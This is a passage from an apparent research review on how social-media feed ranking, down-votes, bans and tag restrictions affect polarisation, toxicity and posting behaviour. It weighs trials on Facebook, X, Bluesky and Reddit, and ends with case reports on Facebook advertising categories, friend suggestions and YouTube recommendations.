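A later criticism concerns the ranked feed used as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the trial to limit false claims of voter fraud. They add that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlaps with the trial.

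Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent fall, applied throughout the trial and affected only ranked feeds, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or about 78 per cent, of the chronological feed's. The gap would have been about 22 per cent instead of 41, roughly half as large but in the same direction.

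The real correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and Meta has not published the dates of most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, that describes 12 of the 63 measures. Meta had withdrawn several of these by early December, while the trial was still running.

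Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair answer to anyone who read the trial as a verdict on ranking in general, but it doesn't address the complaint that the ranking changed partway through and readers didn't know. The journal *Science*, which had published the trial, ran an editorial on the problem, as reported in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

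The measures also matter for the attitude results. If they made the ranked feed calmer than usual, people who left it had less to gain, though nobody outside Meta can say how much less.

### Switching ranking on at X

The Meta trials took ranking away from people who had mostly used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested adding it. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, regardless of which one a person had used before. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which is the default.

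The table gives differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
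| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. People's opinions on current issues moved, but neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation (how people felt about the parties).

The results in the first column come from only 1,206 people, and those for the accounts they follow from only 556, so the intervals are wide. The true effect on policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the effect on views of the Trump investigations anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2. An index of all the questions on policy and current news is more convincing than any single answer. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this shift, although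 the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

A weak test probably doesn't explain the lack of effects in the second column. Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off moved the same index by 0.017 in the conservative direction, and the published P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the figure should have been about −0.12, which is well outside that interval.

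Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed as well. To test this, the researchers examined what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the trial. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to ranking had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in that feed than those who had stayed. Follow lists also preserved the effects of past ranking in Lum and Lazovich's simulation, and this trial provides some evidence that the same happens with real users.

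The support is incomplete because nobody in the trial had ranking switched on and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups. People who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on traits like these and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A better test would switch ranking on for seven weeks and then off for the same people.

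The trial also can't show why the ranking favoured conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the effect to engagement, because conservative posts happened to draw the most at the time. Gauthier and colleagues allow that an owner's preferences might matter. The trial compared only the two feeds, which would be the same under either explanation.

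### Changing one ingredient

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, and the effects of those differences may cancel each other out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed had less incivility but more untrustworthy content. A trial that changes only the amount of hostile material shows the effect of hostility more clearly.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, which *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about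 11 per cent of what participants saw.

The trial lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, it pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their controls (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change was as large as at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 or 5 points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

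The two effects are nearly equal, although the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the second saw only 23 per cent more. The inserted posts matched the reader's own politics, which may have made each one more potent. The similarity may also be due to chance, since the intervals are wide. Either way, nobody can calculate from these figures how much a milder demotion would help.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, but their trial was too small to rule one out. People who saw fewer hostile posts had a reposting rate of 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, a relative fall of 38 per cent. Their rate of likes was 4.15 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent, a relative fall of 16 per cent. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would want to know whether they were before adopting the change.

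A longer trial did find a loss of engagement. In 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, and for six weeks their extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random selection of them. The extension hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, according to an account by one of the team in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Time on Facebook fell by about 9 per cent, and people saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other platforms, such as Reddit.

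This trial also found evidence of a feedback loop through what people wrote, but not through what the ranking learned about them. People who saw less toxic content wrote posts that were less toxic, so exposure to hostility does seem to produce more of it. But the platforms kept offering them as much toxic content as they offered the control group. The ranking didn't detectably adjust to the missing clicks in six weeks, perhaps because it relied on older records or on the behaviour of similar users.

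The team also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out whether users lost anything by engaging less. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. Yet for some of those posts, people asked for more money to read similar ones in future, so they were curious about the quarrel but would have preferred not to see it.

### Alternatives to engagement ranking

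Taking bad posts out is only one way to redesign a feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five alternatives, three of them chosen through an open competition:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
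- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from their usual positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics.

The trial covered 9,386 Americans and ran for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension changed their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. An index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own. Two of the five had significant effects individually: Add News (0.044 standard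 deviations) and the version that also demoted toxic posts (0.042).

These results are closer to the 2020 Facebook result than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Guess and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.032 standard deviations or more. If a chronological feed had reduced polarisation by 0.027, they would quite likely have reported no detectable change. The comparison is rough because the two indices aren't identical, but much of the apparent conflict is that one trial found a very small effect and the other didn't find a slightly larger one.

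The 0.027 could also be a fluke. Polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, and with ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, chance alone gives at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time. All five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, but this is only partly reassuring because they shared one control group, and an oddity in that group would have skewed all five comparisons.

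People spent slightly less time on Facebook (0.37 minutes a day) and Reddit (0.2 minutes), but slightly more on X (0.32 minutes). They also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly in the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes groups. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. None of the alternatives detectably changed empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

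In all these trials, researchers compared feeds against a company's own ranking, whose exact rules outsiders could not see. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues avoided this by building every feed themselves on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the trial, which *Nature* published in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post a lot, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

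Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. No owner with political preferences influenced this ranking, so engagement prediction is enough to produce this kind of amplification. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, although the researchers had expected them to overestimate it.

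The diversified feed had less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Engagement ranking did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. In the earlier trial, by contrast, people wrote less toxic posts when an extension hid toxic ones. Bluesky's users lean left and may have had little hostility from opponents to respond to, which could explain the difference, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

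### What trials on individuals miss

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such trials can't measure what feeds do to a society. They compare a platform to a power grid. Suppose engineers raise the load at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, the chosen substations keep running, and the engineers conclude that load is harmless. If they raise the load at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The two groups again show no difference, even though the added load caused the blackout.

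A trial that changes only a few people's feeds can underestimate or overestimate the effect of changing everyone's. Suppose a calmer feed warms a person towards the other party by 2 degrees, and each degree of warming among their friends adds half a degree, because the friends then post differently. The trial leaves the friends as they were and measures 2 degrees. If everyone's feed changed, the total effect w would satisfy w = 2 + 0.5w, which gives 4 degrees. If each degree of friends' warming added 0.8 of a degree, the total would be 10. If it provoked a backlash of half a degree, the total would be about 1.3. None of the trials measured how much friends' warming affects a person, so researchers don't know whether to scale the results up or down.

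Another difficulty is that the effects of ranking may persist after it is removed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to taking the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week. The users would stay fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. A trial that removes ranking from people who have had it for years has the same weakness, and the result on X is what one would expect if this argument is right. The argument also applies to leaving a platform. In another part of the 2020 project, people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the election shifted their reported votes by 2.6 per cent, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find it striking that a few weeks' absence moved the estimate at all.

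What people post may change more slowly than what they read. In every trial here, almost all of a poster's audience still had its usual feed, so a politician or influencer who relied on outrage had no reason to stop. Stray and colleagues expect that posters would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking, and that the benefits would grow. This is plausible, but posters could also learn to write hostile posts that the classifier doesn't recognise. Six months is long enough for readers to get used to a new feed, but a trial of this kind doesn't show how posters would respond to new incentives.

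Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far when they call these problems fundamental barriers to causal inference. A trial on individuals measures something narrower well: what happens to one person whose feed changes while the rest of the platform stays the same. They explain why a trial might miss a large effect, but give no evidence that the effect exists. Affective polarisation in the United States was rising for decades before social media, and it has not risen consistently in other countries with similar platforms. A null result from Facebook is equally compatible with a large hidden effect and with hardly any effect.

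### How much an operator could control

The re-ranking trials suggest that operators could greatly affect how much hostility people see. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the posts they targeted by 91 per cent, using an extension that could only rearrange what X had already selected. X's engineers can draw on every post on the platform and also change the phone apps, where most people read their feeds. The difficulty of recognising hostile posts is therefore a weaker excuse than it was when classifiers had to rely on keywords.

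Operators have much less control over how people feel. The largest of these changes moved feelings by about 2 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. An operator could not reconcile Republicans and Democrats by re-ranking posts, at least not within six months and by changing one feed at a time.

It is uncertain how much time on the site a platform loses by reducing hostility, and the amount probably depends on the method and the platform. Hiding toxic content reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 9 per cent, a loss that a company that sells advertising would be reluctant to accept. On X, however, people spent slightly more time with the alternative rankings, which suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping them on the site. At least some platforms may therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing their audience, and a company that says otherwise could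 be asked for results from its own trials.

Meta's emergency measures show that a large platform can make such changes quickly when it decides to. Some demoted posts in proportion to a classifier's confidence that the posts contained hate speech or incitement. Jackson reports that catching most of the offending posts required acting on low-confidence guesses too, so the company had to accept more mistaken demotions. Executives were initially reluctant but agreed. The company withdrew the measures in December 2020 and restored them after the attack on the Capitol in January.

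Every successful change also required somebody to describe in advance what to look for. Piccardi and colleagues had a list of eight attitudes, and Stray and colleagues had classifiers for insults and compassion. Both methods would miss a pattern that nobody had named, as would removing politics from an embedding. The methods can also be used to increase hostility, since the extension that made some people warmer towards their opponents made others colder when the researchers reversed it.

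A platform can change its next feed more easily than it can undo the effects of past ones. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follow lists, a platform that switched off its ranking would still show people the accounts it had led them to follow. To undo this, it would have to ask users to review those accounts or give the accounts less weight without telling users. None of these trials tested either approach.

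## Observational studies of posters: how rewards and penalties change behaviour

Those trials mostly changed what people read and gave them little reason to write differently. But posters also receive likes and shares as rewards, and down-votes, restrictions and bans meant to discourage them. Most evidence on how posters respond is observational. Researchers follow real people over time but can't decide who gets rewarded or punished, so they need comparison groups that are as similar as possible.

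### Down-votes on news sites

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied reader comments on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. The commenting service Disqus gave them records of 42 million comments and 140 million votes. People who get down-voted tend to write worse comments in the first place, so the researchers matched authors before comparing them:

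1. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone, and treated the prediction as a measure of its quality.
2. They paired comments of almost identical predicted quality, one well received and the other badly received. These meant the top and bottom quarters of a site's comments by share of up-votes, among comments with at least ten votes.
3. They also matched the authors on how many comments they had written before and how well voters had received them.
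4. They compared the quality of each author's next three comments.

On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. The quality of authors' comments fell after a bad reception on all four sites, and did not change consistently after a good one. In a similar comparison of posting frequency, badly received authors then posted about 30 per cent more often and well-received authors about 20 per cent more often, while authors whose comments got no votes posted about 15 per cent less often. Badly received authors also voted others down more in the week after the bad reception than in the week before it. If the people they vote down respond in the same way, down-voting could spread the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

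The matching is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The model's predictions correlated only 0.22 with the votes comments received, so voters probably saw insults or sarcasm that it missed. Someone who had just written a rude comment may have been in a bad mood and would have kept posting rude comments even if nobody had voted. Cheng and colleagues found the same decline when commenters moved on to other articles, so a single quarrel can't be the whole explanation, but a bad mood that lasted all week still could be.

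Some of the decline may also be regression to the mean. The badly received comments in the matched pairs had an average predicted quality of 0.828 on CNN, compared with 0.810 for all badly received comments. Commenters who have just written better than usual tend to write worse next time. Matching on past votes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

"Badly received" is also relative. On Breitbart, the cutoff for the bottom quarter was 96 per cent up-votes, so a comment with 19 up-votes and one down-vote fell below it, though few people would feel punished by that. On CNN, the cutoff was 73 per cent.

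People posted more after either positive or negative responses and less after none, which suggests that attention affects posting frequency more than approval does. Cheng and colleagues propose ignoring bad comments instead of voting them down. Demoting a post is similar, because fewer people see it and respond. However, a demoted poster may react differently from an ignored commenter, because the poster has lost an audience and the commenter may never have had one. Operators can also hide disapproval, as the commenting service later did with down-votes.

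### Learning to express outrage

Rewards seem to affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that posting in four large datasets fitted a model of learning from rewards. In an accompanying experiment, changing how often people received rewards changed how soon they posted again.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, asked whether rewards also change what people say. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier to recognise outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about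 airline staff dragging a passenger off an overbooked plane.

When a person's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. At that rate, someone who normally sends ten outraged tweets a week would send about a quarter of a tweet more. The 2 to 3 per cent figure accounts for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers and the response to their other tweets.

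A growing scandal could produce the same pattern. An outraged tweet on Monday gets many likes because the story is spreading, and by Tuesday there is more to be outraged about. The result held when the researchers adjusted for events on particular days, but that adjustment could miss a story that grows within only one political camp. On the other hand, the estimate may understate what people learn over the years. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history of tweeting, who may already have adjusted to earlier feedback.

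People in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's own politics. Likes also affected them less. They may have copied the people around them, or angry people may follow other angry people.

To separate cause from selection, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a "new" network. One group saw a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and the other saw a feed in which none did. Participants then chose 30 times between posting a tweet expressing outrage and posting a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

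In the first experiment, people who had just read an outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by nearly 5 to 1 in their first choice, and those who had read a neutral feed favoured the neutral one by about 1.7 to 1. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to choose them.

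These experiments show that people can work out what a network rewards when likes are the goal, but not how much people care about likes when they have something to say. The researchers also did not change any rankings. They argue that a feed affects how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it gets and what its author learns. That is plausible, but in the Bluesky trial that Brady later helped to run, engagement ranking had no significant effect on what people posted, though a trial of 2,000 people could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 per cent.

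### From individual posters to the supply of posts

Even small effects on posters might eventually change what there is to read. Clementson (2026) argues this in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In this account, ranking rewards certain messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and says this explains how weak or mixed effects on readers' beliefs can coexist with serious risks to the wider information supply.

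The two can coexist, but that doesn't show the supply has got worse. Clementson opens with the trials by Guess and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, but neither measured changes in the supply.

The share of hostile posters could also rise through selection, without anyone learning to write differently. Suppose that 10 of 100 posters are hostile, and that 2 per cent of the hostile posters give up each month, compared with 5 per cent of the others, because hostile posts get more response. After two years, about six hostile posters and 26 others remain, so the hostile share has risen from 10 to 19 per cent. Research on how individuals change, such as that of Brady and colleagues, would miss this. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They found that people whose comments got no votes were the most likely to leave, and that badly received commenters stayed longer than well-received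 ones.

A more direct test compares what the same posters produce before and after the ranking changes. Lischka and Garz (2023) found no rise in clickbait from German news outlets after Twitter introduced ranking, which counts against the idea that every poster soon adapts to a new ranking. But news outlets have reputations to protect and readers who reach them in other ways, so they have less reason to adapt than someone whose income depends on a single platform. Clickbait is also only one way of attracting attention, and this result doesn't show whether the outlets' posts became angrier.

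Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, agree with Clementson that users learn what gets a response, but emphasise that what they learn can change. They say people quickly discover that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. In their research, adding an incentive to share accurate information reduced misinformation and kept users engaged. This fits Brady's second experiment, in which people learned whichever style the network rewarded. Professional creators may not respond as strongly, since a new kind of reaction button would not replace the income from a large audience.

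### Altered spellings on Instagram

Operators also impose penalties of their own, which users may try to get around. Instagram blocked searches for several tags used by a community that shared material promoting eating disorders, and put warnings on other tags. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the community had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that altered spellings in this community became more common over time.

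*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the 2016 study, links the new spellings to more content for people to view and engage with. Posts under these spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. According to the headline, banning words makes the problem worse.

The comparison of severity only weakly supports that headline. People who made the effort to learn an altered spelling may have been more seriously ill than the rest before Instagram's restrictions. Their posts would then make the altered tag's content look more severe even if nobody had got worse. A count of posts also leaves out anyone who searched for the original tag, found nothing and gave up.

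Some of the new spellings may have had a purpose other than evasion. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Whatever its purpose, each new spelling is another that a detector can miss, and in the simple model of demotion, missed posts accounted for most of the growth.

Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Either change would reach people in difficulty as they search, which blocking the search can't do.

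### Reddit's community bans

In 2015 Reddit went further than restricting searches and closed several of its user-run communities, including one devoted to ridiculing fat people and one devoted to racist abuse. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, compared people who had posted in these two communities at least five times with users of similar communities. They matched people on account age, how much they had posted and how well other users had scored their comments.

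| After the ban | Ridicule community | Its matched users | Racist community | Its matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Members who stayed on Reddit used at least 80 per cent less hate speech than before, with no comparable fall among the matched users. The researchers measured hate speech with short lists of hateful words typical of each community. On longer, automatically generated lists, the gap between members and matched users shrank by 82 per cent for the ridicule community and 59 per cent for the racist one. Many members became more active in other parts of Reddit, but hate speech did not rise significantly there. Some tried to start replacement communities, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks.

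This is strong evidence that the bans reduced hate speech on Reddit, but weaker evidence that they changed the members. The researchers counted everything members wrote on the site, which before the bans included their posts in the closed communities. Members may have used fewer of those words largely because the communities where they used them had closed. A word list based on posts from before the bans would also miss any new slang, as Instagram's restrictions missed new spellings.

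A larger ban had a much smaller measured effect on the users who stayed. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular closed communities. Of these, 15.6 per cent left Reddit, compared with about 2 per cent of regular users of three large communities that stayed open. The toxicity of those who remained fell by 4.1 per cent.

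The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 80 and 4 per cent. Cima and colleagues scored the general toxicity of what members wrote elsewhere on Reddit before and after the ban, instead of looking for a community's favourite insults. Together, the results suggest that a ban removes a gathering place and some of its members, but makes the rest only slightly more civil.

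About 5 per cent of users became over 70 per cent more toxic, as the original deviance spiral would predict of people who resent a punishment. In a group this large, though, some people would change that much over 14 months anyway. Most of the users who became more toxic did not become markedly more active or get more engagement, so their influence was limited. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021), which tracked members' activity and in-group vocabulary, also found varied reactions. According to Cima and colleagues, it found that the most active members cut their activity drastically.

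### Communities that moved elsewhere

A ban can succeed on Reddit and still move the problem to another site. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites: The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, a forum for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers compared the 120 days before Reddit acted with the 120 days after.

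Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55 per cent of their earlier average at The_Donald and by 73 per cent at Incels, and fewer newcomers joined. The remaining users posted more often on average because those who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit. The researchers found this by matching people who used the same name on both sites. These people typically posted less after the move, by roughly 40 per cent at The_Donald.

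Members of The_Donald did become more toxic in posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats or leftists. The share of these posts that was toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42 per cent increase. Changes in the use of "we" and "they" also pointed to a stronger group identity. In the Incels community, most changes in content were not significant.

The total number of toxic posts can fall even when the rate of toxicity rises. If the number of posts fell to 45 per cent of its earlier level and each post was 1.42 times as likely to be toxic, the number of toxic posts would fall to about 64 per cent (0.45 × 1.42). The actual number of toxic posts about those targets was probably lower still, because members also mentioned the targets less often. Outsiders would come across fewer toxic posts, but a larger share of what the remaining members read would be toxic.

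The fall may not have been permanent, since activity on The_Donald's new site rose sharply after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The higher toxicity may reflect resentment, but members also no longer had to follow Reddit's rules, so some may have begun to write what they had previously held back. A comparison community that had moved by choice would have helped to separate the effect of the punishment from that of the new surroundings, but there was none.

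### When penalties suppress, displace or amplify

A penalty is more likely to suppress deviance if it cuts off attention. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that removing influencers reduced attention to them across the internet, not just on the platform that removed them. Visible criticism can increase attention instead. Cima and colleagues review an earlier study which found that tweets with warning labels often got more engagement because people replied to debunk them. Private warnings avoid drawing this attention. In a randomised test on Twitter, warning people before they posted a toxic tweet generally reduced toxic content, although a small fraction of users became more toxic.

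Reddit's "quarantine" is closer to demotion. It removes a community from search results and the front page and warns visitors before they enter, but leaves the community open. According to the research summarised in the study of influencers, quarantines reduced activity, especially the arrival of newcomers, but did not produce a lasting fall in toxicity, racism or misogyny in those communities. If demotion works similarly, it can limit a group's audience but is unlikely to reform its members.

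Displacement depends on how easily people can regroup. Altering a spelling takes no effort and keeps a group on the same platform, with access to the same audience. Replacement communities on Reddit were easy to create, but Reddit could close them too. A separate website needs organisers and has to attract its own visitors. Earlier research found that users who behaved antisocially were more likely to move to alternative platforms. Some of those who move also keep using the mainstream platform, so displacement doesn't always separate them from its other users.

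A gradual penalty can give a group time to prepare. Reddit quarantined The_Donald in June 2019 and did not stop most members from posting until February 2020. In between, its moderators built a backup site and advertised it at the top of the forum. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend acting before a community is large enough to move. However, an operator that acts earlier has less evidence and will sometimes punish a group that would have settled down.

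Penalties seem most likely to amplify the behaviour they punish when they give the poster attention, as down-votes may, or when they drive away a group's moderate members and leave the committed ones together. The evidence for this amplification is weaker than the evidence that bans reduce activity, because angry people attract penalties and might have become angrier anyway. An operator could test for it by randomly varying how it penalises similar borderline posts and then following the posters, including on other sites where possible, so that it doesn't count everyone who left its own site as a success.

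## Case reports: patterns that outsiders found first

Instagram and Reddit knew which groups they were dealing with when they restricted tags and closed communities. In several other well-known cases, a reporter, researcher or puzzled user revealed that a platform had grouped people or posts in a way its staff apparently hadn't intended. Some of these patterns would have been hard to find from inside the company, though others were plainly visible.

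### Advertising categories with names

In September 2017, Julia Angwin, Madeleine Varner and Ariana Tobin of the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers target people in the category "Jew hater". Software had created this category and a few like it from phrases that people typed into the education and work fields of their profiles, and together the categories contained nearly 2,300 people. The reporters paid $30 to promote three posts to this audience, and Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes.

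The first group they chose was too small to advertise to, so the system suggested adding people interested in the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and antisemites. It may have, but software that offers large categories whenever an audience is too small could make the same suggestion.

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use and accepted blame for not finding it first. Facebook withdrew the categories based on profile fields. The following week it restored about 5,000 common ones, such as "nurse" and "teacher", after staff reviewed them.

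This pattern went unnoticed only because nobody had looked for it. The category had a plain English name, and searching the list for a few slurs would have found it. Although nobody can read every phrase that users type, a company can offer advertisers only the phrases that somebody has read, and Facebook did so within days.

Sam Dean reported in the Los Angeles Times in 2019 that Facebook let advertisers target hundreds of thousands of people it had inferred were interested in Joseph Goebbels, Heinrich Himmler and other Nazis. These people presumably included history students as well as admirers. In 2022 Meta removed many categories related to religion, politics, health and sexual orientation. Advertisers could still upload a list of customers and have the system find similar people. Groups formed this way have no names, so reviewers can't screen them by name.

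### Connections people had kept apart

Facebook's "People You May Know" feature suggests friends based partly on the address books that users upload from their phones, which include the details of people who never agreed to the upload. Two strangers who have the same psychiatrist's number in their phones therefore share a connection that neither has told Facebook about. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that a psychiatrist's patients had begun to appear in one another's suggestions, and she suspected that having the psychiatrist's number in their phones had linked them.

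Hill found more cases for Gizmodo in 2017. A sex worker who kept separate email addresses and phone numbers for work saw clients among the friend suggestions on her personal Facebook account. A man who had secretly donated sperm to a couple saw their child among his suggestions. Facebook named general factors, such as mutual friends, shared workplaces and imported contacts, but did not explain individual suggestions, so Hill could not establish which signal had led to each one.

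Some startling suggestions would occur by chance. If a billion people each see 50 suggestions, a one-in-a-million coincidence happens 50,000 times. Many of Hill's cases also came from readers who contacted her because they had seen an odd suggestion, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such suggestions occur.

The effect of the profile suggestions is easier to identify than the effect of YouTube's recommendations. A client who knew only someone's working name would have had trouble finding that person's personal profile without the suggestions, whereas a viewer of far-right videos might well have found the next one without YouTube's help.

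The general risk was foreseeable, although no engineer could have predicted these particular exposures, since Facebook doesn't know who is whose client. People keep phone numbers for doctors, landlords and former partners as well as friends, and after Hill's report in 2016 the company had a published example. Hill found no way to opt out of the feature. By 2022 Meta had added a tool that lets people delete a phone number or email address that others have uploaded and block further uploads. The tool removes only one of many signals, and it helps only people who know it exists.

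### Family videos on YouTube

In YouTube's best-known case, a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the videos themselves. The New York Times' *On YouTube’s Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles* describes a home video from Brazil of a ten-year-old girl and a friend playing in a backyard pool. It reached 400,000 views within days, after YouTube began recommending it to people who watched other videos of partially clothed young children.

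The signal was viewing behaviour. A recommender that places videos close together when the same people watch them can form such a group without any concept of childhood or sexual interest. If one in 10,000 people on a platform with two billion users seeks out videos of this kind, that is 200,000 people. When some of them find a home video that only about 40 relatives have watched, their views soon make up most of the system's data on it. A popular video with a varied audience is much less vulnerable.

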